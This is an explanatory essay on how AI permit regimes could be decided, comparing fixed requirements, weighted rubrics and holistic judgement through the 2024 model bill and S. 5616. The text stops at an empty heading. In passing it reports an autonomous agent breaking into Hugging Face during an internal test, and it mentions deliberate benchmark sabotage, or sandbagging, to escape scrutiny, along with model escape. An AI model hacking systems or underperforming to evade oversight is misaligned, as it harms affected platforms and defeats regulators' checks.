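# Deciding AI permits by rubric: holistic judgement, fast-track routes and vague criteria

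## What an AI permit is and what has to be decided

An AI permit, or licence, is official permission that a developer must obtain before training, holding or deploying an AI system. Governments have run permit systems for drugs, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors for decades. Some politicians, researchers and AI companies want one for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publicly argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The idea then lost support in Washington but returned in 2026, after OpenAI's competitor Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered having officials review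 the most capable models before release.

A government that wants to require permits has to decide who needs one, who grants it, and how the official reaches a decision. The official can check the application against requirements known in advance, or weigh it as a whole against a list of considerations. This choice strongly affects how well applicants can predict the decision.

### The parts of a permit regime

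The first thing to decide is which activity needs a permit. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible US regime that would license the hardware for making frontier models, the creation of the models and their dissemination. A regime that covers only dissemination has a large gap. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A permit requirement for public release would not have applied to that test, but one for training or for use inside the company might have.

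The next decision is the trigger threshold, which determines whether a system needs a permit at all. The FRONTIER Act, a federal oversight bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original run and any substantial modification afterwards, according to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). New York's AI safety law imposes its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both thresholds are attractive because officials can verify them fairly easily, but neither measures danger. A developer that produces a dangerous model with a smaller training run stays under a compute threshold. The EU addresses this by letting regulators designate smaller models directly, as CSIS notes, but this makes the boundary less predictable.

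The criteria are the conditions for granting a permit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presents "unacceptable risks" in those areas. The areas are fairly definite, but somebody still has to decide which risks are "unacceptable".

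That somebody is the decider. Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection do the testing, and would leave the power to block with the government. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has a more drastic answer in a framework that she released in October 2026. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress itself to operate, and a new federal authority would decide for smaller ones. (The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet say who would have to apply.)

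A permit regime also needs a deadline for the official's decision, a rule for what happens if the deadline passes, and a list of conditions the official may attach to an approval. Under Jayapal's framework, executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury, and each charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Conditions like these give the official an option between refusal and unconditional approval.

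Last, someone has to be able to reopen a refusal, usually a court or a more senior official. Precise criteria make this easier, since a judge can check whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations much more readily than she can review an official's judgement that the risk seemed too high.

### Telling a permit from its neighbours

People often use "licensing" loosely for any strict regulation of AI. A permit regime can usually be distinguished from other strict regulation because the developer may not proceed if the official says nothing.

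Registration fails this test. Large frontier developers must register through a new New York portal by 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reports, and the state may take enforcement action against those that don't. But a registered company does not have to wait for an official to approve its next model. Reporting duties also fail the test, because the model is typically in use by the time there is an incident to report. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days.

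An audit is an outside examination of whether a company does what the law or its own safety policy requires. An audit alone leaves the developer to decide when to release a model. If a statute required a clean audit before release, the auditor would in effect be issuing permits. Under liability rules, the developer also chooses when to release the model, and a court may order it to pay afterwards if the model causes harm.

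A power to stop a running AI system looks more like a permit, but here too the developer can keep running the system unless the government acts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports.

It is unclear whether some proposals count as permits. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei suggested in November 2026 a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If the developer can proceed once that period ends, without needing approval, this is a delay rather than a permit. His June proposal is harder to classify. It takes as its model the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify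 a new aircraft design before the maker can sell it, and this suggests a permit. But a government power to "block or deter" deployment could equally be a veto, under which the developer may go ahead after the tests unless the government objects.

When the office is short of staff, applications pile up under a permit regime and developers can't release their models, whereas under a veto models are released unexamined. A permit regime that treats applications as approved when the office misses its deadline works like a veto.

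### A speed limit, "drive safely" and a driving test

Traffic law has examples of both ways to set the criteria. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a fixed requirement, because the authorities decide what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive safely" is an open criterion, because an official decides what it means only when she applies it to a particular driver on a particular road. Legal theorists call the first a "rule" and the second a "standard". The word "standard" can be confusing, because engineers use it to mean a technical standard, a detailed specification that a standards body issues.

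A rubric is a list of factors for assessing an application, with or without points. An examiner's marking sheet for a driving test is one example. Suppose the sheet lists mirrors, signalling, steering and care around pedestrians, each marked from 0 to 5, and the pass mark is 15 out of 20. A candidate who gets 5 on each of the first three and 1 on care around pedestrians passes with 16. If the sheet also requires at least 3 on every factor, he fails.

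Under holistic judgement there is no formula. The examiner may still fill in the sheet, but she isn't bound by the marks and decides from the whole drive whether this person is fit to be on the road alone. She would presumably fail the man who scored 16. She might also pass a woman who scored 14 because of early nerves and then drove well for half an hour, though another examiner might fail the same woman. An applicant therefore learns rather little from the rubric unless he also knows whether the marks determine the result.

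The same forms appear in AI policy. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is a fixed requirement, and "unacceptable risks" is an open criterion. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill that would have officials use a rubric. A regime can also mix the forms, using an exact compute threshold to decide who must apply and a holistic judgement to decide who gets the permit.

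### Why some people want permits and others don't

The usual argument for permits is that some harm from a released model cannot be undone. This is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take back the copies. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off, so the argument for permits in that case depends on harm that happens before anyone reacts, such as a biological attack. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if poorly designed, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

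The second argument concerns incentives. A company earns the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the harm if things go wrong. Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly took the conduct of the chip maker Nvidia in December 2026 as evidence that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). She was asking for binding laws in general, and an audit duty or strict liability would also change a company's incentives. The incentive argument therefore supports regulation, but it supports permits in particular only when combined with the point about irreparable harm. President Trump rejects even the general case for regulation, since he has encouraged "self-policing" and, in AP's account, has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition.

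His objection is partly about delay, and the best evidence for it comes from a supporter of AI regulation. Amodei complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, in part because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and may be unsafe. He also says AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An AI permit need not take nearly as long as drug approval, but even a one-year review would hold a model back for a good part of its useful life. Amodei now thinks some slowing is desirable in its own right, but people who think the main danger is losing a race with China will see the same delay as a loss.

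Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024 he thought this was a reason not to pass detailed AI legislation, because nobody knew how the risks would appear or how to test for them, and Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. If he is right and officials know what a safe model looks like, they can set fixed requirements. If they don't know, they can refuse to license anything, or they can rely on open criteria and their own judgement.

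Another objection is that permits entrench large firms. The usual worry is cost, since a company with a thousand lawyers can get through an application that would ruin a start-up. In Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, David Strom claims that Anthropic wants regulation run through a network of institutions that the company and its associates control, so that it would in effect supervise its competitors. Whether or not he is right, anyone designing a permit system has to decide who pays and appoints the evaluators. Jayapal, by contrast, wants to use licensing to counter entrenchment. Broadband Breakfast reports that under her framework a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Whether permits favour incumbents therefore depends on the threshold, the conditions and the choice of evaluators.

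Permits also raise concerns about political control. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A permit would add to that power, since an official who can refuse a release can also hint at what would make her more willing to approve it. Supporters of regulation recognise this danger too. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against overly broad regulatory power, and Amodei would confine the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism. Confining the power in this way helps more against an official who openly objects to a chatbot's politics than against one who hides the same motive by citing "unacceptable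 cyber risk".

Some critics also think permits are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A permit regime is designed to approve some applicants, but Casar and Sanders think no applicant should be approved for systems of that kind.

### The law in December 2026

No US statute requires a developer to obtain a permit before releasing an AI model. Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a comprehensive licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, and Congress has not passed any. In late November 2026, the federal approach still relied mainly on voluntary safeguards, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The main recent change is a timetable for companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. They have agreed to hire external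 auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first compliance review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Export law is a partial exception because it can restrict who gets access to a model. CSIS records that the government used it on 12 June 2026 to bar people who are not US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model.

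The states have gone further than Congress, but they haven't required permits. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, Tam writes. Even audit requirements have been hard to pass. According to CSIS, legislators in both California and New York included outside evaluation in earlier versions of their bills but later removed it.

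Permits are now before Congress as well. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the United States already has a form of de facto licensing, in which developers wait for official approval although no statute requires a permit.

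## A bill that decides permits by rubric

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is a model bill that lays out a whole permit system, including judges and prison terms, but doesn't specify what an applicant has to do to get a permit. The group offers the bill to congressional offices to use in whole or in part (*Model Legislation*, 2024). At the launch, Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that only federal legislation can make advanced AI development safe (*Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, April 2024).

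Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes or paraphrases the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He describes the permit process as a holistic judgement based on rubrics, with no fixed requirements. He thinks the bill is serious and thoughtful, so his complaints about the process carry more weight than those of people who oppose any AI permit. His reading is weaker on the agency's rulemaking powers, because he at first left those sections to Google's chatbot Gemini and looked at the text himself only after a critic quoted it.

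### Which systems would need a permit

The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. Tier 1 covers systems whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training), and their developers presumably have no duties. A system enters tier 2, "medium concern", at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer must register a training plan in advance, giving the maximum compute, location and purpose of the system, and must then test the system every month. If the system reaches 80% on any benchmark the bill lists, the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now belongs to tier 3, "high concern", where the permit requirement begins.

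Tier 3 also has a definition in words. It covers any system with a capability that could pose major security risks, and any system at or very near the frontier of AI development, on the grounds that nobody yet fully understands the threats from such systems.

The bill gives the agency 12 months after passage to define tier 4, "extremely high concern", with deployment requirements to follow within 30 months. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer has mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned (reliably does what its developers intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Mowshowitz expects the answers to be no for any system that deserves the label, so he reads tier 4 as a ban until somebody finds better techniques. He would have liked at least a provisional definition,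 because a ban with an unknown threshold could apply much too early or much too late.

Today's leading models would be well inside this regime. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times the tier 2 line, and Mowshowitz thought in April 2024 that 10²⁴ was too low. He doesn't name the benchmarks for tier 3, but frontier models have since passed 80% on most of the well-known general tests of that time, so at least one would probably reach the mark. The scores may not matter, because a model like Anthropic's Mythos is in tier 3 simply by being at the frontier.

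A developer can avoid the benchmark trigger by making its model do badly on purpose, a weakness that compute thresholds don't have. The bill therefore makes it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to get less scrutiny. Mowshowitz thinks it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application. Jules Robins, the only other person who took up his public request to read the bill, worried that the tiers might miss a powerful model that was trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, but gained broad capabilities as a by-product.

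### Four permits for one model

A developer in tier 3 needs separate permits for hardware, training, model weights (the trained parameters) and deployment.

The hardware permit covers one collection of machines, and the owner must apply again before substantially changing or adding to it. The training permit covers one system, with the features the developer declared in the application. The weights permit gives the right to possess one set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, so a substantial change to either requires a new application.

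There are good reasons to keep these apart. A thief can steal weights the developer never meant to release, and a model can do harm during internal tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The drawback is that a developer that trains one model on one cluster and then makes two substantial updates could have to file ten applications, one for the hardware and three for each of the three versions.

How many it files depends on what counts as a substantial change or a new feature, which the draft leaves unclear. Mowshowitz asked Gemini and got the speculative answer that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count as a feature, while an improvement in the model's speed or efficiency would not. He points out that speed and efficiency improvements matter more for safety. Gemini's answer has no legal force, but a developer's lawyers would have to answer the same question before every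 update.

The bill exempts existing systems through a grandfather clause, offers a form of under two pages for specialised uses such as weather forecasting, and provides for fee exemptions for research and open-source projects. It doesn't set the fees.

### What the rubric contains

Section 8 requires the agency to write its own rules for how applications are scored and what it takes to get approved, and to update them as needed. The precautions the agency may require include outside audits, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), limits on compute use, watermarks and liability insurance. If it decides not to require one of the listed precautions, it must explain why.

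Some factors apply to every kind of permit. The agency has to score the applicant's plan for insuring against or otherwise reducing the risks, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, and its demonstrated ability to forecast what its systems will be able to do. It also has to score the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Unlike the rest, reputation is something an applicant can't improve by writing a better application. Two companies could submit identical safety plans and get different scores. That may be reasonable if one has a record of ignoring its plans, but it also allows the favouritism that Mowshowitz fears.

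Each permit also has its own factors. For hardware, the agency looks at how well the applicant checks its customers' identities and protects against hacking and physical theft. For weights, it looks at similar safeguards and at how dangerous the weights are. For training, an applicant should state the maximum capabilities it intends, explain why these are safe, and have a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop during the run. It needs a plan for what to do if the predictions are wrong, which may include a complete halt. It should also give a compute budget and a schedule, say who will receive what information during training, and have ways to detect unauthorised access and stop the model from escaping.

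Some of these items could easily be hard requirements. Whether the applicant has stated a compute budget, for example, is a yes-or-no question. Others can't be, at least for now, because there is no scientific consensus to judge them by. An official who scores a theory of capability growth is giving her opinion of it. Mowshowitz likes the list but thinks more of the items should be hard requirements and fewer should earn points.

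The deployment factors determine whether the public gets the model. Mowshowitz lists seven but notes that he merged two, so the table lists all eight and shows how an open-weight model would do on each.

| Deployment factor | Could an open-weight model do well on it? |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the system is robustly aligned under plausible conditions | No. Users can remove the alignment by further training |
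| A plan for traceability | No. The developer can't follow the copies |
| A plan to prevent use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety law | No. People anywhere can download the model |
| A plan to keep later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from raising the risk | No. Users make these changes on their own machines |
| A plan to monitor the system and shut it down if needed | No. The developer has no switch |
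| The danger that the system could advance AI capabilities | Depends on the model |
| The danger that it could survive, replicate or spread on its own | Depends on the model |
| Direct catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and hacking | Depends on the model |

Even a developer that keeps its weights private would have trouble with some of these factors. The one about places without adequate law could force it to block users in whole countries, and Mowshowitz thinks a company with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere. He is also puzzled by the factor about later changes, since fine-tuning would need a new permit anyway. One possible answer is that the plan is meant for people who would fine-tune the model without a permit.

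### The problem of open weights

By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model gets zero on five of the eight deployment factors. He concludes that if the drafters take their own rubric seriously, a high-concern model with open weights has to be illegal. He thinks any reasonable set of safety factors would give the same result once one accepts that the models are dangerous, so he doesn't see this as a flaw in the rubric.

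Instead of that ban, the drafters added a subsection on open-source frontier systems. It requires the agency to consider fairly both the risk that nobody can remove such a system from the market once it turns out to be dangerous and the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". The subsection also forbids automatic determinations, so an official has to assess the system on all the rubrics and may not refuse it a permit merely because the weights are open.

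The clause controls how the official reaches a decision but has little effect on what she decides, so it is hard to say how much it protects anyone. Suppose the agency gave all eight factors equal weight and added up the points. An open-weight model could then get at most three eighths of the total, and any higher pass mark would work as a ban, even if the official filled in every line. The agency could avoid this with a low pass mark or with heavy weights on the three factors about the danger of the model itself. It could also drop the arithmetic and judge the application as a whole, but it could still refuse every open-weight model as long as it wrote out its reasons each time.

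Mowshowitz says he doesn't see how a system could be high-concern under this structure and still be fine to release with open weights. He is probably right about models placed in tier 3 because they can help with biological weapons. But tier 3 also includes models merely because they are near the frontier, before anyone has shown that they can do anything dangerous. Such a model might do well on the three factors that concern danger, and its developer could argue that there is little need to trace or shut down a harmless model. The ban on automatic determinations would at least guarantee that somebody hears this argument. Whether it succeeds would depend on the weight the agency gave each factor, or on the official.

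### One application, from panel to court

Suppose a developer has finished a tier 3 model, already holds the other three permits, and applies to deploy it. The agency picks three "AI Judges" at random to hear the case. These are human officials whom the Administrator appoints, and Mowshowitz suggests changing the name. Private technical evaluators help the panel, which can approve or refuse the application, attach conditions, or request revisions.

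The target for a decision is 60 days. Because the deployment permit covers the final version of the model, this period can hardly begin before the developer has paid for most of the training. The drafters accepted that the agency might not have the capacity to meet the target. Mowshowitz finds this too relaxed, given how long other federal queues have become. The bill would let the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base pay in many posts, which should help. If the panel were still late, the developer would have to wait, since using a frontier model without a permit would be an offence.

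A developer that loses can go to an appeal board, which may choose to consider the case afresh. The board's membership is fixed, so chance plays no part in who hears the appeal. After that the developer can sue. Mowshowitz objects to this structure because it gives companies several chances to win. Criminal courts allow repeated appeals because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. For AI permits, he argues, the worse error is releasing a dangerous model, so he would prefer less stringent requirements and only one attempt to meet them.

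Robins's reading of the bill partly answers the objection that only companies would put pressure on the agency head. Robins mentions a second official in the agency who has legal standing to contest a head who isn't cautious enough. But Robins also complained that confidentiality could stop the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting. The case for appeals also looks stronger when a randomly chosen panel makes the first decision using loose criteria. Two panels could easily disagree about the same application, and a fixed appeals board is one of the few ways to make their decisions consistent.

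A developer that trains a model after the agency has rejected its application, or knowingly breaks the conditions of an approval, commits a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz dislikes the incentive this creates, because a developer that expects a refusal might be at less legal risk if it never applied.

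### Learning the bar after paying for the model

Mowshowitz's main objection to the rubric is that it has no weights and no pass mark. A developer gathers expensive resources, tries to score as high as possible on everything, and then hopes for approval without knowing what will decide the outcome. The training permit helps a little, since an official has looked at the project before the main spending begins. But it doesn't commit the agency to approve deployment, and two of the hardest deployment factors, alignment and catastrophic risk, depend on the finished model.

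He is also wary of scoring. He wants a well-defined set of safety and security requirements, each of which the applicant must meet, and he doesn't want an official to grant a permit because an application ticked seven boxes out of ten. A total score would let an applicant make up for poor security with good paperwork. The missing pass mark he complains about is a further problem, because nobody can plan for an unspecified score.

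Yet he doesn't think exact requirements would be enough. A company that wants to get round technical rules can usually find a way. If officials can't consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, getting the same protection requires much stricter rules for everybody. If they can, somebody has to decide which companies to trust. He admits he doesn't know of a better alternative to broad discretion, though he would give the agency more guidance than the drafters did.

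The drafters defend the bill's flexibility by arguing that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write the details. They made this point most directly in reply to a critic who thought their model legislation put too many technical definitions into the statute. They answered that today's definitions might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five, so section 6 lets the agency change them by regulation. The main task of a Deputy Administrator for Standards would be to keep the regime up to date.

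This is a good reason to let the agency change the criteria, but it doesn't explain why the bill should start without any. For the tiers, the drafters wrote in an initial figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and gave the agency the power to revise it. They could have done the same for approval, for example with a provisional list of deployment factors on which a zero means refusal. Their best excuse is probably that a compute figure was easy to pick, whereas nobody in 2024 could say with much confidence how good a monitoring plan had to be. Even so, developers could have planned around a provisional bar, and critics could have suggested corrections to it.

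The agency could also tighten the rules more easily than it could loosen them. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called section 6 "a sort of one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would have to make formal findings before making them easier. Other clauses fit this description. The agency would have to review every year whether the tier 3 thresholds are adequate, but not whether they are still necessary. A court could set aside a stricter scoring criterion only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency could also bring a new rule into force without the usual 60-day wait if it found that delay would be dangerous.

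The drafters presumably wanted this asymmetry, since a mistaken release is more likely to be permanent than a mistaken refusal. As a result, the unknown pass mark is more likely to rise than fall between when a developer starts training and when it applies to deploy the model.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected to these powers more fundamentally and called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. Mowshowitz thinks this is overblown but agrees with him about one clause. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency normally may not issue substantially the same rule again. Under the bill, changing a single important threshold or penalty by 20% would make the rule count as a different one. Mowshowitz would delete the clause, which does seem hard to defend, since an agency that needs to respond to new technology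 can explain what has changed instead of just changing a number.

### The Senate's narrower rubric

Eight months later, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill that also relied on rubrics but gave the official much less to judge. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by an Under Secretary. It never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

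S. 5616 applies to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, are accessible to users in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for work in certain sensitive fields, such as biology or cyber operations. The Under Secretary designs an evaluation, which the developer runs on its own model before deployment. The developer then submits the results with a written notice, and the Under Secretary can choose whether to open a review. In a review, she uses "standardized rubrics" to judge whether the model has sufficient safeguards against producing outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

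"Sufficient" is still an open criterion, and S. 5616, like the model bill, has no pass mark. But it reduces the uncertainty in other ways. The Under Secretary has to establish a baseline of how far a person could get towards creating such a threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation measures what the model adds to that. She can't require tests for any other risks, so loss of control isn't part of the evaluation. The bill has no factor for reputation. Because the developer runs the official evaluation itself, it knows the results before it notifies anyone, and it could probably try the tests on early versions while it can still change course. The Under Secretary also has to send the rubrics to Congress within a year of enactment, though the bill doesn't require her to publish them.

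An open-weight model would have a better chance of getting a permit under S. 5616 than under the model bill. S. 5616 expressly counts an open-source release as deployment, but its rubrics concern safeguards against dangerous outputs and give no separate marks for tracing copies or shutting the system down. The developer's main difficulty would be that users can remove the safeguards, and the Under Secretary would have discretion to decide how much that matters.

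S. 5616 sets longer deadlines than the model bill's 60 days. The Under Secretary must finish a first review within 90 days of accepting the notice, and she has five more days to tell the developer the result. If she prohibits the model, she must explain why. The developer can then ask her for a second review and can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day deadline, so a developer that did both in turn could spend about nine months in review. S. 5616 has no independent panel or appeal board, so the whole process stays inside one department. The Attorney General can go to court to enforce a prohibition, and anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison.

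Despite these penalties, S. 5616 is closer to a veto than to a permit. It forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but it does not require a developer to wait for her decision after giving notice. A company that serves its model from its own computers could launch at once and withdraw it if she objected. If a developer published open weights on the first day, a prohibition on the ninetieth day could not recall them. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps have closed this gap by requiring notice 90 days before release, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for the notice and the evaluation.

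## Fixed requirements, scores and holistic judgement

Both 2024 bills specify which factors officials would consider, but not how they would combine those factors into a decision. There are four main ways to do this, and a model that passes under one can fail under another.

### Four methods

Under a checklist, an official refuses the permit if the applicant misses any item, however well it does on the rest. An item can be a yes-or-no question or a minimum score on a test.

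Under a weighted sum, officials give each factor i a score xᵢ and multiply it by a weight wᵢ for its importance. The total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the developer gets the permit if S is at least T, the pass mark.

A weighted sum with minimums requires S to reach T and each xᵢ to reach its own minimum. If all the minimums are zero, this is the plain sum. If they are so high that anyone who meets them all also reaches T, it is a checklist.

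Under holistic judgement, the official has the factor assessments in front of her but, like the driving examiner, decides without a formula.

### Two systems under each method

Suppose an agency scores every system from 0 to 10 on five factors. System A is mediocre on all five. System B is excellent on four, but its protection against misuse is so weak that a patient user can talk it into helping with a biological weapon.

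| Factor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft of the weights | 6 | 9 |
| Protection against misuse | 6 | 2 |
| Monitoring and shutdown | 6 | 9 |
| Evidence of alignment | 6 | 9 |
| Incident planning | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the checklist requires at least 7 on every factor. Both systems fail, A on all five factors and B on one. Now suppose the agency uses a weighted sum with a pass mark of 5.5 and weights that add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, A gets 6.0 and B gets 7.6, so both pass. If the agency puts 0.6 on misuse and 0.1 on each of the others, B falls to 4.8 and fails. A gets 6.0 under any weights because all its scores are the same. If the agency uses equal weights but also requires at least 4 on each factor, A passes and B fails, although B has the higher total.

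An official who judges the whole case might do the reverse. She might refuse A a permit because one small team runs all five of its safeguards, so problems in that team could weaken them all at once. She might let B's developer serve two hundred companies whose staff it has vetted, on condition that it fixes the misuse problem before anyone else gets access.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
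| Checklist, at least 7 on every factor | Refused | Refused |
| Sum, equal weights | Granted (6.0) | Granted (7.6) |
| Sum, weight of 0.6 on misuse | Granted (6.0) | Refused (4.8) |
| Sum, equal weights, at least 4 on every factor | Granted (6.0) | Refused (7.6, but 2 on misuse) |
| Holistic judgement | Refused | Granted for vetted users |

The outcome depends as much on where the thresholds are set as on which method is used. A would pass a checklist that required a minimum of 6, but would fail a pass mark of 6.5 under any set of weights. A different official could also have decided both cases the other way.

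### How a sum lets strength pay for weakness

When the weights add up to 1, the distance between the total and the pass mark is the weighted average of the distances on the separate factors:

S − T = w₁(x₁ − T) + w₂(x₂ − T) + … + wₙ(xₙ − T)

System B scores 3.5 points below the pass mark on misuse and 3.5 points above it on each of the other four factors. With equal weights, its total is 2.1 points above the mark. It would pass even with a zero for misuse, with a total of 7.2.

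Giving misuse more weight makes a low misuse score harder to offset, but higher scores on other factors can still do it. With equal weights, one extra point on any other factor makes up for a point lost on misuse. With a weight of 0.6 on misuse and 0.1 on each other factor, it takes six extra points. B fails only when misuse carries more than half of the total weight. But with a weight of 0.6, a system that scores 10 on misuse and zero on everything else gets 6.0 and passes, even though it is unprotected against theft and cannot be shut down.

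Adding up scores works well when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a university loses little by admitting a student who is weak in algebra but strong in geometry. Safety is often different because an attacker looks for the weakest point. A developer's good incident plan doesn't prevent someone from getting a model's help with a pathogen.

Some safeguards make up for others, though. If a developer monitors conversations closely and bans dangerous users within minutes, it matters less that its model sometimes fails to refuse. A fixed minimum for misuse doesn't reflect this. Adding up scores lets good monitoring offset weak refusals, but it gives B just as much credit for protection against theft, which doesn't help against a customer with an ordinary account.

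Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. In high-risk settings, one score below its threshold would mean refusal, so even an accurate system couldn't get a permit without adequate human control. For low-risk administrative uses, a government could choose to use a weighted sum of the scores instead.

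Where human safety or critical infrastructure is at stake, Saparning also counts measurement error against the applicant. The lower end of each score's confidence interval has to clear the threshold, so a system that scored 72, give or take 5, would fail a threshold of 70. This last step is exact, but much of the judgement happens earlier, when somebody scores "alignment" out of 100 and each government chooses its thresholds.

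### Transparency, accessibility and fit

The legal scholar Colin Diver compares criteria by three qualities in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). A criterion is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without too much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

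His example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of keeping them on exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could ban anyone aged 60 or over from flying commercial aircraft. Everyone would understand this rule, but it would ground many fit pilots and may let some unfit younger ones fly. The regulator could instead ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This matches its aim more closely, but people will interpret it very differently. Or it could publish tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The tables might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but they would be hard to use.

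Diver then considers turning "unreasonable risk" into a rubric by attaching a list of considerations, such as age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience. He thinks such "laundry lists" add rather little transparency unless someone specifies what the items mean and how much each one counts. The deployment factors in the 2024 model bill are a list of this kind. If the drafters did supply meanings and weights, Diver would expect the criterion to become harder to use or to fit its purpose less well.

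A formula doesn't guarantee transparency either, because a developer that knows the weights still can't predict the result if it can't predict the scores. For example, if an evaluator gave System B a 4 for misuse instead of a 2, B would pass under both the sum that gives misuse a weight of 0.6 and the minimum of 4.

Diver suggests that a regulator could test a criterion by asking a sample of people to apply it to hypothetical cases. The criterion is more transparent the more they agree with each other, fits better the more they agree with the regulator, and is more accessible the less time they need. He warns that these measures are expensive and imperfect. An AI agency could probably afford them, though, because it would only have to send a few invented applications to the developers' lawyers and its own officials before adopting a rubric.

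### The case for judgement

People who prefer holistic judgement usually accept that its outcomes are hard to predict. They rely on three premises: nobody can list the dangers of a new model in advance, a developer can pass fixed tests without having a safe model, and a requirement strict enough to stop the worst applicant is too strict for the rest. Mowshowitz defends broad discretion mainly on the last two premises, while the drafters of the model bill relied more on the pace of change.

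#### Dangers that nobody listed

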